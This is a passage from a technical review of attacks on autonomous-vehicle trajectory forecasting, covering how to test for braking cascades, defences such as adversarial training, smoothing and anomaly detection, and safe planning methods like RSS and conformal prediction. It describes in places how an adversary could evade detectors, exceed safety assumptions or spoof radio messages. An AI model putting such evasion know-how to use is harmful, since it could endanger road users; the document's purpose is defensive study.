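where "false" and "true" refer to C's forecast. The disturbance grows at vehicle $n$ if $g_n$ is greater than one.

The numbers in the table are invented, and braking above 5 m/s² counts as unsafe. C's figures are for the braking its planner chose, since nothing ahead required it to brake.

| Vehicle | Corrupted input | Braking with true forecast | Braking with false forecast | Change $\Delta_n$ | Growth $g_n$ |
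|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Yes | 0 m/s² | 6.0 m/s² | 6.0 m/s² | – |
| First follower (D) | No | 0.5 m/s² | 4.7 m/s² | 4.2 m/s² | 0.7 |
| Second follower | No | 0.6 m/s² | 6.9 m/s² | 6.3 m/s² | 1.5 |
| Third follower | No | 0.5 m/s² | 2.6 m/s² | 2.1 m/s² | 0.33 |

The false forecast affected three vehicles besides C, but only the second follower had to brake unsafely. That one indirect effect makes the chain a cascade with two links. D braked safely but still passed the disturbance on, so a test that stopped at D would have found no cascade.

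These measures don't capture a vehicle that swerves instead of braking, so the tester also needs to record lane departures and close encounters with vehicles in other lanes.

### Traffic that can't react

Many driving tests replay recorded traffic around the car. Bouzidi and colleagues chose this method so that the surrounding traffic would behave identically whichever forecasting model they tested. This is sensible for comparing models, but not for measuring chain effects. A replayed follower can't brake in response to the car ahead, so the test exaggerates the effect on that follower. The vehicles behind it also repeat their recorded movements, so the test misses any effect on them.

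The nuPlan benchmark can also simulate vehicles that react to traffic, using the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead (*Towards learning-based planning*, 2024). Pedestrians and cyclists still don't react. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) points out that IDM vehicles can't react to vehicles in adjacent lanes. An IDM vehicle therefore won't swerve if C moves alongside it, though a real driver might.

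*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the simulated vehicles that followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) with ones that had learned from recorded driving. This change reversed the ranking of two planners on difficult scenes. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed fell from 75.2 to 67.3 points out of 100, while a learned planner rose from 68.8 to 75.7.

To save computing time, Peng and colleagues let only some vehicles in their learned traffic react, chosen by their distance from the tested car and their speed and heading relative to it. The rest replay their recorded movements, so a chain that reaches one of them ends there, even if a real driver would have reacted.

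### Followers that almost never crash

Simulated drivers can also be too good at avoiding collisions. In Peng and colleagues' tests, surrounding vehicles that followed the IDM collided with each other at a rate of 0.17%, compared with 0.44% for vehicles controlled by learned models.

The traffic simulator SUMO has a similar problem. According to SUMO's *Safety* page, its default drivers are "supposed to never reduce the gap below the minGap", which is normally 2.5 metres. They also reconsider their speed at every time step, so with steps of a tenth of a second, their reaction time can be about a tenth of a second.

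In the earlier braking chain with short headways, the fourth follower needed to brake at 8.2 m/s² when the reaction time was 1.2 seconds. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the same formula gives only 2.1 m/s². A simulation that uses the shorter time would show the disturbance fading in a situation where human drivers might crash.

A tester can give drivers in the traffic simulator SUMO longer reaction times and make them misjudge distances or speeds. By default, SUMO responds to a crash by moving the rear vehicle to the next stretch of its route, which removes an obstacle that the cars behind would have had to avoid. The tester needs to change this setting so that crashed vehicles stay in place for a chosen time and a pile-up can develop. SUMO also records a collision by default whenever the gap between vehicles falls below the minimum, even if they don't touch.

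### Runs that drift apart

The paired test depends on two runs with the same inputs producing the same traffic. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that repeated tests in the CARLA simulator gave noticeably different results, even with the same starting conditions and events. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) reports that several common simulators still have this problem, partly because they run many calculations at once and the timing varies.

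Even a perfectly repeatable simulator can give misleading results. If all the vehicles draw their random choices from one shared sequence and C's braking causes one extra draw, every later vehicle receives a different number, and a car across town may change lanes for no reason connected with C. Giving each vehicle its own random sequence prevents this. With separate sequences, C's braking can still make one driver miss a green light, and the traffic may look completely different ten minutes later. That difference is a real consequence of the false forecast, but it is weak evidence of whether the first reaction endangered anyone nearby.

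To allow for such drift, a tester can run each version many times and measure how much a vehicle's behavior varies when nothing has changed. Only differences larger than that variation should count. Comparing only the first seconds after C's reaction also helps, but too short a period would miss the end of a long chain.

### Choice of scenes and what to count

Testing one scene can't establish how common cascades are. If the car behind C has a long gap, the chain may end immediately, even with a badly wrong forecast. A tester therefore needs to vary the gaps, speeds, reaction times and random seeds. Testing in a second simulator is also useful because results can differ between simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a lane-keeping system that failed in two simulators and completed the same road in a third.

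Some methods of finding dangerous scenes may discard cascades. *KG-ASG* (2026), which generates attacks on driving systems, treats simultaneous collisions between several vehicles as false successes and keeps only scenes with a single colliding vehicle. This makes it easier to identify which vehicle caused a crash, but it could remove some of the cases most relevant to chain effects.

Collision totals leave out near misses, such as those in two of Gaber and colleagues' attack runs. Time to collision (TTC) reveals many of these, but it is defined only when the gap between two vehicles is closing. A car following ten metres behind another at the same speed has no TTC, yet it may be unable to stop in time if the car ahead brakes. Required braking and headway are therefore useful additions.

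### The closest existing test

No published test appears to combine learned forecasts, several independent planners and following vehicles that can react. The closest is probably the CARLA experiment in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), where two cars share processed lidar data. One car, the attacker, alters its data so that the other detects a third vehicle up to half a metre from its real position. After a series of these shifts, the victim's tracker and its forecasting model, GRIP++, falsely predict that the third vehicle will change lanes.

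The victim braked for no reason in 9 of 12 runs on a clear road. On average it lost 11.7 km/h, about half its speed, within a second (roughly 3.3 m/s²). In another 10 runs, the attacker made a stopped vehicle seem to be outside the victim's lane, and the victim braked late in 4 of them. The experiment shows that a corrupted forecast can change how a simulated car drives, but it included no measurements of vehicles behind the victim.

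*RealEngine* (2025) simulates several vehicles driving at once, each controlled by its own copy of a driving model, which such a test would also need. But its reported scores are averaged over all the vehicles, so they wouldn't show which one disturbed the others. To test for a cascade, researchers would have to corrupt one vehicle's forecast in such a simulation, add followers with realistic reaction times, and compare each vehicle across paired runs.

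## Detecting and resisting corrupted forecasts

In a cascade, only C has false information, so the best place to stop the chain is inside C, before its planner acts. Developers can train the forecasting model to resist crafted trajectories, or they can have C clean up the observed path or check each forecast before its planner uses it.

### Training on crafted trajectories

Adversarial training shows the model crafted trajectories while it is still learning. For each training scene, software searches for the small changes $\Delta$ to the observed path that make the forecast worst, and then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce that worst error:

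$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\Delta}\; L\bigl(M_\theta(X+\Delta),\,Y\bigr)$$

Here $L$ is the error that training is meant to reduce. When Cao and colleagues did this with AgentFormer, it removed about half the error the attack had added but made ordinary forecasts worse.

Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, tried to make adversarial training more efficient by having the model learn what a vehicle is doing as well as where it will be. Their network compresses each scene into a short list of numbers. One number stands for the vehicle's time headway, three stand for going straight, moving left and moving right, and the rest can hold anything else. When a recorded scene clearly shows the true headway or direction, the training also corrects these numbers directly. If a crafted trajectory makes the model mistake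 a left turn for going straight, the training puts extra weight on fixing that mistake.

The researchers tested three attacks, each limited to moving positions by at most one metre. One maximised the average displacement error, one pushed the forecast sideways and one pushed it along the road. The table gives the errors in metres on Argoverse 1. The last three rows are averages over models trained on different attacks.

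| Defence | Attack on average error | Sideways attack | Attack along the road | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.17 | 1.66 | 3.78 | 1.43 |
| Smoothing paths in training | 4.67 | 1.45 | 3.23 | 1.50 |
| Smoothing paths in use | 4.32 | 0.75 | 3.54 | 1.68 |
| Training on random disturbances | 4.62 | 1.09 | 3.24 | 1.54 |
| Standard adversarial training | 3.79 | 0.67 | 2.44 | 1.67 |
| Semantics-guided training | 3.51 | 0.61 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
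| Semantics-guided, mixed with normal scenes | 3.73 | 0.72 | 2.13 | 1.64 |

Semantics-guided training gave the lowest errors under attack, but it increased the error in normal traffic by 22%, and by 52% on Argoverse 2. The paper reports that the method cut errors under attack by 32% to 73%, but its results include a cut of only 26% when the attack targeted average error on ApolloScape.

Jiao and colleagues treat a sideways error of 0.3 metres as enough to enter the next lane on a local road. The defended models still fail by that standard, since their lowest average sideways error under attack was 0.41 metres. Tan and colleagues assume a wider lane, with a metre on each side of the car, which allows for a larger error.

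An adversary who knows which attack the developers trained on can choose a different one. Under attacks along the road, the semantics-guided model had an error of 2.52 metres when trained only against sideways attacks, and 1.30 metres when trained against attacks along the road. Standard training had the same weakness, with errors of 3.01 and 1.64 metres. Unlike the targeted attack by Tan and colleagues, none of the three attacks steers the forecast to a chosen place.

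In *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise*, Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues (2026) retrained five current models on paths with realistic random errors. Before retraining, errors in positions received by radio made the forecasts up to six times worse. After retraining, the forecasts were at most 1.2 times worse at the noise levels used in training and 1.5 times worse at higher levels. But random noise is much easier to resist than a crafted trajectory. In tests by Jiao and colleagues, training on random disturbances helped far less than adversarial training, and on Argoverse 2 it made the attack along the road more effective.

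Other researchers train the planner instead, alternating between generating dangerous traffic and improving the planner's response to it. According to *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), earlier systems of this kind often used only about 500 scenarios because they depended on slow simulators. This training may help the planner cope with dangerous driving by others, but it doesn't correct a false forecast.

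### Smoothing the observed path

A crafted trajectory often depends on precise shifts of a few centimetres, so smoothing it may remove the attack's effect. The simplest method averages neighbouring positions. In the table above, this more than halved the error from sideways attacks but barely helped against attacks along the road. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues combined smoothing with retraining and reduced the error under attack by about a quarter.

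A Kalman filter, a more sophisticated version, predicts the next position from the motion so far and combines that prediction with the new measurement. Salehi and colleagues found that forecasts still became up to four times worse with such a filter, so it helped much less than retraining. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (Da Silva Martins et al., 2026) instead gives the forecasting model a measure of how uncertain each position is, so that it can rely less on doubtful ones. This might help against roadside objects that disturb the lidar. It probably wouldn't help against crafted driving, because the adversary vehicle really is where the sensors detect it.

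Randomised smoothing adds noise instead of removing it. The car makes $N$ copies of the observed path, disturbs each one with random noise $\varepsilon_i$, runs the forecasting model on all of them and averages the results:

$$g(X) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M_\theta(X+\varepsilon_i)$$

If the model makes the false forecast only for one exact sequence of positions, it will not make it for most of the noisy copies. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026), using 20 copies and the drivable trajectories from *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025). The attack could move positions by up to a metre. The table shows the average displacement error in metres for the setting that worked most consistently for each model without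 retraining.

| Model and traffic | No attack, unsmoothed | No attack, smoothed | Attack, unsmoothed | Attack, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, left turns | 0.47 | 0.47 | 2.06 | 2.02 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | 0.12 | 0.34 | 6.34 | 2.71 |
| ADAPT, left turns | 1.17 | 1.16 | 2.95 | 1.43 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

The reduction in error under attack ranges from almost nothing to more than half. Where Trajectron++ improved most, its error in normal traffic also rose most, almost tripling. The results depend heavily on the choice of noise. With strong noise on the acceleration and steering instead of the positions, Trajectron++'s error at roundabouts under a 25-centimetre attack rose from 4.99 to 10.60 metres.

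The paper reports no attack designed to defeat the smoothing. An adversary who knows about it could search for a trajectory that corrupts the forecasts from most of the noisy copies, not just the forecast from the original. Averaging can also produce an unrealistic forecast. If half the forecasts show A staying in its lane and half show it cutting in, the average runs along the lane marking, where A is unlikely to drive.

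### A guarantee with narrow limits

With enough noisy copies, it is possible to prove that no small change can push the forecast too far from the truth. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, did this for pedestrians. They count how often the forecast from a noisy copy stays within a set distance of the pedestrian's real path. If the share of safe forecasts is at least $p$ and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the guarantee holds for every change up to the size

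$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With noise of 0.4 metres and a safe share of 99%, $R$ is 0.93 metres. That allowance covers all the observed positions together. Spread evenly over one pedestrian's eight positions, it allows about 33 centimetres each.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. In the main tests on data measured in metres, a forecast counted as safe if its average error was at most two metres, which can be the difference between the pavement and the road. Only one of 20 forecasts had to be that close. A stricter version that covers nearly all the forecasts gave no guarantee at two metres for AgentFormer in the one scene reported.

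The main tests also used 10,000 noisy copies per prediction. The calculation needs the pedestrian's real future path, so a developer can certify recorded scenes, but a car can't certify a forecast before acting on it. An adversary who knows the limit can make a larger change.

### Looking for unnatural driving

The car can look for signs of unnatural motion in another vehicle instead of correcting the forecast. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues tested a detector for uneven acceleration. It caught most trajectories crafted to corrupt the forecast but also flagged more than a quarter of normal ones.

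An adversary can avoid this detector by adding an acceleration limit to the search. The drivable trajectories used in the smoothing tests already have such a limit, and Schumann and colleagues chose them partly because simple filters don't easily detect them. The limit weakens the attack, so the detector is useful even if it never raises an alarm.

The car can also compare the neural network's forecast with that of a simple physical model, such as one that assumes constant velocity. A large difference may mean that the network is wrong, or that it has recognised an upcoming lane change, which is the reason for using a network at all. If the alarm threshold is half a lane's width (1.85 metres), almost every correctly forecast lane change will trigger an alarm. The false forecast that made Apollo brake hard might not, because it moved sideways by only 1.27 metres on average.

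A more careful check asks only whether the forecast is physically possible. Suppose a vehicle moves 3.7 metres sideways into the next lane, accelerating sideways for half of the time $t$ and slowing its sideways motion for the other half. The sideways acceleration it needs is

$$a = \frac{4 \times 3.7}{t^2}$$

A car can reject a forecast that another vehicle will change lanes in one second, because that would need an acceleration of 14.8 m/s², which is more than any ordinary car can achieve. A three-second lane change needs only 1.6 m/s², so an adversary can pass this check by making the car predict the slower lane change.

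### Waiting to see what the vehicle does

A false forecast eventually conflicts with what the vehicle does. Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, use this to detect when a model has become unreliable. After each forecast, the car measures the error $\epsilon_t$ and updates a running score:

$$W_t = \max\left(0,\; W_{t-1} + \log\frac{g(\epsilon_t)}{f(\epsilon_t)}\right)$$

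Here $f$ describes how common an error of that size is in normal traffic, and $g$ how common it is when something is wrong. Ordinary errors lower the score towards zero and suspicious ones raise it, so it usually takes a run of suspicious errors, rather than one bad forecast, to reach the alarm threshold.

The researchers tested the method on trajectories crafted with the 2022 method of Zhang and colleagues. When both error patterns were fully known, the score raised an alarm after an average of three samples. When only the average and spread of each pattern were known, it took eight samples. Two standard statistical tests took 15 and 50 samples. In one illustrated run, the delay was 14 samples.

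The paper doesn't convert these delays into seconds. If a sample arrives every half second, as positions do in ApolloScape, three samples take 1.5 seconds and 14 take seven seconds. The car must also wait three seconds before it can measure the full error of a three-second forecast. The fastest alarm would then come about 4.5 seconds after the false forecast, and C has probably braked by then.

Comparing only the start of the forecast would save time but provide little evidence. In the three-second lane change above, the vehicle should have moved 20 centimetres sideways after half a second and 80 centimetres after one second. The first distance is hard to distinguish from sensor noise, and a car at 90 km/h travels 25 metres in the second it takes to observe the larger one. Tan and colleagues' attack also gives most weight to the end of the forecast, so the early part may be almost correct.

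*Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) improved the method by using separate thresholds for easy and difficult traffic, since forecasting errors are normally larger at a busy junction than on a motorway. In simulated sequences that switched realistically between easy and difficult traffic, the average detection delay fell from 18.7 to 11.2 steps. The calculation takes 5.1 milliseconds, so nearly all of the delay comes from waiting for evidence.

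False alarms are a problem too. The paper reports a false-alarm rate of about 0.035, which under its own definition means one every 29 steps, or every 14 seconds at two steps per second. In the comparison on simulated sequences, false alarms occur only once every 2,200 to 3,000 steps, but that is still roughly every 20 minutes. An adversary can also stop the attack before the score reaches the threshold, so this kind of check is better at limiting a long attack than at preventing the first reaction.

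### Checking radio messages

Misbehaviour detection is the search for false messages sent between connected vehicles. It mainly targets authorised senders who lie, because signatures already let receivers reject messages from outsiders.

The simplest checks test whether a message is plausible. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) describes two. The receiver drops a message if the sender claims to be further away than its radio can reach, or if the claimed distance doesn't fit the receiver's estimate from the radio signal. The receiver doesn't lower the sender's trust score, because the estimate is noisy and penalties reduced trust in honest vehicles. It also can't check forwarded messages this way, since it has no signal from the original sender.

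Distance checks are a poor defence against a false lane change. If A is 50 metres directly ahead and claims to be one lane over, the claimed distance is only 14 centimetres longer than the real one. Comparing A's reported positions with its reported speed also fails if A shifts every position by the same amount. This constant offset is one of the attacks in VeReMi, a public collection of simulated messages for testing detectors. VeReMi also includes accurate messages that the sender deliberately delays. At 90 km/h, a half-second delay places the sender 12.5 metres behind its real position. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) uses both the constant offset and the delayed messages.

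C's own sensors can expose a false position if A is in view, but honest messages also contain errors. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026) found that ordinary satellite-positioning errors alone can create ghost vehicles when a car combines radio messages with its own sensor data. In one test, this created four ghosts on average. A strict comparison would therefore reject many honest messages. Sensors also can't check a vehicle hidden behind a lorry, where radio is most useful.

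C can also ask other witnesses for reports. In many trust systems, a vehicle or roadside unit collects reports from several vehicles and gives more weight to senders with a good record. *A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (Shahariar and Phillips, 2025) considers roadside units more accurate than passing cars because they collect more reports. But collecting reports can delay the decision, and a sender with a good record may still lie. An adversary could build up trust before lying or, if the system allows it, pose as several witnesses.

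Witnesses also can't confirm what A intends to do. If they all observe A's crafted driving and use similar forecasting models, they may all report the same false lane change.

It is hard to say how much safer these checks make traffic. Gaber and colleagues point out that researchers usually judge detectors by how many false messages they find, often in recorded messages, and pay little attention to how the vehicles then move.

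### Why the next car's checks find nothing

Suppose none of these defences works and C brakes. D, the car behind, runs the same checks on C, and they pass because all of D's information is true. C's motion is real, the forecast that C will stop is physically possible, and C does stop. C's radio messages match what D's radar measures, and every witness confirms them.

An alarm could even make things worse. If C brakes suddenly for no visible reason, it may trigger D's anomaly detector. If D then discounted its forecast of C, it might brake too late when C really was stopping. These checks can therefore prevent a cascade only by preventing C's first reaction. Once C has reacted, D depends on its following distance and its brakes, as in the platoon controller by Lyons and colleagues.

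### A thousand false alarms for each attack

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one encounter with another vehicle in 100,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal encounters. The attack rate is invented. In ten million encounters, the result would be:

| | Encounters | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 95 |
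| Normal driving | 9,999,900 | 99,999 |

The detector raises about 1,050 false alarms for each real one, so less than 0.1% of its alarms are real. Catching the 5% of attacks it misses would hardly change this. To make half of the alarms real, the developers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from one in 100 to about one in 105,000. The 2022 acceleration detector would raise more than 30,000 false alarms for each real one.

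Requiring two detectors to agree would help if their mistakes were independent. Two detectors with the accuracy in the example would together catch 90% of attacks and raise about 11 false alarms for each real one. But detectors that examine the same observed path will often make the same mistakes; for example, both may mistake a driver's swerve around a pothole for an attack.

### What the car should do on an alarm

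If C braked hard at every alarm, the detector in the example would cause about 1,050 needless hard stops for each attack it caught, while the attack might have caused only one. Guo and colleagues describe a car that brakes suddenly because of a false forecast and risks being hit from behind. Braking for a false alarm could create the same risk.

They suggest handing control to a human driver, but a person who hasn't been watching the road may need several seconds to take over, and a robotaxi may have nobody at the wheel. Both of their detection papers leave the car's own response to future work.

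A mild response makes more sense when almost every alarm is false. Slowing by 0.5 m/s² for two seconds reduces C's speed by only 1 m/s and gives it a little more room. C could also stop relying on the suspicious forecast alone, but shouldn't discard it, because A may really be about to cut in. An adversary who knows about the detector might also set it off on purpose by driving oddly, which requires no access to the forecasting model. If C responds mildly, the adversary causes little more than a brief slowdown.

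*Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* (2025) describes a planner that considers both normal and hostile behaviour by other vehicles, whether or not an attack has been detected. Planning only for hostile behaviour would make the car too cautious.

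## Planning safely when a forecast may be false

No detector catches every corrupted forecast in time, so C's planner also has to limit the harm from forecasts it can't verify. Several planning methods let it do this without determining whether A is hostile. Most come with a guarantee that depends on an assumption an adversary may be able to break.

### One next action for several futures

Suppose C's model predicts that A may either stay in its lane or cut in. A contingency planner makes a separate plan for each case but requires both plans to begin with the same action. C takes that action, observes A for a fraction of a second, and plans again.

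Alsterda and Gerdes (2021), in *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems*, built a version with a normal plan $n$ and an emergency plan $c$:

$$\min_{u}\; \sum_{k} \bigl(P^n j(x_k^n,u_k^n) + P^c j(x_k^c,u_k^c)\bigr) \qquad \text{with } u_0^n = u_0^c$$

Here $x_k$ is the car's state at step $k$, $u_k$ is the command, $j$ is the cost, and the weights $P^n$ and $P^c$ add up to one. Only the emergency plan has to avoid the hazard. Because the two plans share their first command, the car never takes a step that makes the emergency plan impossible.

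The weight $P^c$ only changes how early the car starts to prepare. In a simple simulation, a point had to clear a hurdle ten steps away that might rise to a height of 1. A worst-case planner moved up by 0.1 at every step. The contingency planner's first move was $P^c/(P^c+9)$, which is 0.027 for a weight of 25% and zero for a weight of zero. It could still clear the hurdle in every case. An adversary who only changes the probability of a cut-in therefore can't remove C's escape route.

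Alsterda and Gerdes also tested the planner on a two-ton car that drove at 12 m/s past a parked car whose door might open. The test car moved 11 centimetres away from the parked car before the door opened, then steered around the door when it did. But the researchers had already given the planner the door's position, width and opening speed. They warn that the method may not suit obstacles that can appear instantly.

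To defeat such a planner, an adversary has to remove the dangerous future from the planner's list. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* that the guarantee covers only the futures the planner has modelled. A planner may also stop preparing for the alternatives once it is confident enough in one future, and their review gives 95% as an example threshold. At that threshold, a crafted trajectory that raises the forecast chance of A staying in its lane from 90% to 96% would end C's preparation for a cut-in.

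*CoPlanner* (2025) describes a planner that generates possible futures with its own learned model and gives each one equal weight. A corrupted model can distort all of them. If only one future in ten shows a crash, that future counts for a tenth of the score, and the planner may still choose the risky plan.

Contingency planning handles false threats better. If C's planner treats A's falsely predicted cut-in as one of several possible futures, C can ease off slightly and wait for more evidence instead of braking hard.

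### Every position a vehicle could reach

A planner can also ignore the forecast and consider everything A could physically do. The reachable set contains every position A could occupy after $t$ seconds. If A drives at speed $v$, can accelerate at $a$ and can brake at $b$, the distance $s$ it covers along the road before it could come to a stop satisfies

$$vt - \tfrac{1}{2}bt^2 \;\leq\; s \;\leq\; vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2$$

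If A is travelling at 25 m/s and can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at up to 8 m/s², it will be between 34 and 54 metres further on after two seconds. If it can also accelerate sideways at up to 3 m/s², it could be up to six metres to either side, which is more than one and a half lanes.

A corrupted forecast can't change this set, because the calculation uses only A's measured position and speed. Camouflage and roadside objects can still change it, because they alter those measurements. The larger problem is that in dense traffic, the sets of all the neighbours soon cover the road, and a car that has to avoid them all stops moving. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem.

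*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) uses reachable sets only for the backup plan. At each step, the planner searches for a "hopeful" plan whose next step still leaves a fallback path that is safe wherever the other road users could be. The car takes that step if the planner finds such a plan, and otherwise follows the fallback from the previous step. A car that starts with a safe fallback will always have one as long as the reachable sets are exact or too large. In practice, the researchers shrink the sets by assuming that others obey traffic rules, so an adversary who breaks one of those rules can drive outside the set.

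### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed preparing for the worst *reasonable* behaviour instead of the worst possible. They work at Mobileye, a company that makes driving technology, and call their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its best-known rule sets the minimum gap between a rear vehicle at speed $v_r$ and a front vehicle at speed $v_f$:

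$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a_{\max}\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

The formula assumes that the front vehicle suddenly brakes at $b_{\max}$. During its response time $\rho$, the rear vehicle may still be accelerating at $a_{\max}$. It then brakes at no less than $b_{\min}$. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear vehicle covers before stopping, and the last term is the distance the front vehicle covers.

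*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, gives example values of 0.3 seconds for $\rho$, 2 m/s² for $a_{\max}$, 4 m/s² for $b_{\min}$ and 8 m/s² for $b_{\max}$. If both vehicles drive at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the minimum gap is

$$7.5 + 0.09 + 81.92 - 39.06 \approx 50 \text{ metres}$$

That is a headway of two seconds. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Minimum gap | Headway |
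|---|---|---|
| None | 50 m | 2.0 s |
| Front vehicle can brake at 10 m/s² | 58 m | 2.3 s |
| Rear vehicle can brake at only 3 m/s² | 78 m | 3.1 s |
| Rear vehicle responds after 1.2 s | 86 m | 3.4 s |
| Front vehicle can stop instantly | 90 m | 3.6 s |

If the gap becomes too short, the rear vehicle must respond within $\rho$ and then brake at $b_{\min}$ or more until the gap is safe again or the vehicle has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a vehicle that does this never hits the one ahead. When a gap first becomes unsafe, it is still just long enough for the required response, so the vehicle either regains a safe gap or stops in time. The same reasoning applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a computer theorem prover to confirm the proof for driving along a lane.

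This rule does not need a forecast of what the front vehicle will do, because it always allows for sudden braking. It therefore blocks one of the reactions in the three-car case, since C may not accelerate into the minimum gap behind B even if the false forecast of A is convincing.

An adversary can break the guarantee by braking harder than $b_{\max}$ or by making C measure the gap wrongly. It can also cut in at short range, which immediately makes the gap unsafe. The adversary would be responsible under RSS, which has a rule against reckless cut-ins, but that doesn't protect a vehicle close behind C when C brakes.

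Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found weaknesses in the formula that exist even without an attacker. A car can't determine exactly how well the vehicle ahead brakes, or how much grip its own tyres have on a wet bend. The formula also misses some crashes partway through braking. If the rear car has much better brakes, the cars can collide before stopping even though their calculated stopping points are safely apart. The researchers added a second condition for this case. They also warn that a gap long enough for an icy hill would be so long on dry, flat roads that few people would want to use the car.

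Mobileye describes RSS as the basis of its own driving policy, so the choice of these values matters in practice.

### Filters that override the planner

A safety filter sits between the planner and the controls and changes a command only if it would be unsafe. One common type measures safety with a "barrier function" $B$, which is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. Given the planner's command $u_{\text{plan}}$, the filter chooses the closest command that satisfies its condition:

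$$\min_{u}\; \lVert u - u_{\text{plan}} \rVert^2 \qquad \text{with } B(x_{k+1}) \geq (1-\gamma)\,B(x_k)$$

where $\gamma$ is greater than zero and at most one. For instance, $B$ could be the measured gap minus the RSS minimum. If 10 metres are left above the minimum and $\gamma$ is 0.1, the next command must leave at least 9. The car can approach the limit, but more and more slowly.

Zheng and colleagues note that such a guarantee depends on how accurately the filter models the car and the road. During an aggressive cut-in, there may be no command that satisfies the condition. Many filters also use a different safe region for each situation, such as "A has committed to cutting in" and "A has not". Zheng and colleagues describe how a safe state can become unsafe when the car's software switches from one situation to the other, although no vehicle has moved, and the filter must then react immediately.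 An adversary could therefore use a false forecast to trigger the switch and make the filter brake hard, even if the planner would have waited.

A filter that relies only on measured distances doesn't have this problem. But it can't respond to a real cut-in until A is in the lane, and by then a crash may be unavoidable. This is a good reason to give the planner the forecasts and the filter the measurements, so that one corrupted forecast doesn't affect both.

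### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction measures how wrong a forecasting model has been and puts a safety margin of that size around its next forecast. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) combined this method with a planner that avoids the whole margin, and tested the combination in simulations of a mobile robot and a self-driving car.

The tester first runs the model on $N$ recorded scenes that it didn't train on. The score of each scene is the largest distance between forecast and real position at any step:

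$$s_i = \max_t \lVert \hat{y}_i^t - y_i^t \rVert$$

The margin is the $k$-th smallest score, with $k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable failure rate. With $N = 99$ scenes and a failure rate of 5%, $k$ is 95. If the 95th smallest score is 1.2 metres, the next vehicle has at least a 95% probability of staying within 1.2 metres of its forecast path. This holds for any forecasting model, because a less accurate model gets a larger margin.

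The guarantee requires the new scene to be "exchangeable" with the recorded ones, which means roughly that it could equally well have been one of them. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) warns that such margins can mislead when new data come from a different source. A crafted trajectory is an extreme example, because the adversary chose it to cause an unusually large error. Including attacks in the recordings at their real frequency would hardly help, because the 95% is an average over all encounters. If attacks are rare, the margin can fail in every attack and still meet the guarantee.

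Even without an attack, C's own driving can break the assumption. If the margin shrinks, C drives closer to other people, who then behave differently from the people in the recordings. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with "adversarially robust" conformal prediction. The method starts with a very large margin, records how others react, calculates a new margin $r$ and adds an allowance $M$ for the effect of the next change in driving. If that change can shift another person's path by at most $\rho$ metres, the score can grow by at most $\rho$, so $M = \rho$ is enough.

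To be 95% sure of a margin that works at least 95% of the time, the method's formula requires about 600 recorded runs after each change. The researchers tested the method on a simulated car with a pedestrian and on a simulated quadcopter.

The "adversary" in this mathematics is mainly a change in C's own behaviour, which shifts the path a person actually takes. An attack on a forecasting model shifts the forecast instead. An allowance for such an attack would have to cover the largest change in the forecast that small changes in the observed path can cause. The forecast can change much more than the observed path does, as it did in the camouflage tests by Ju and colleagues.

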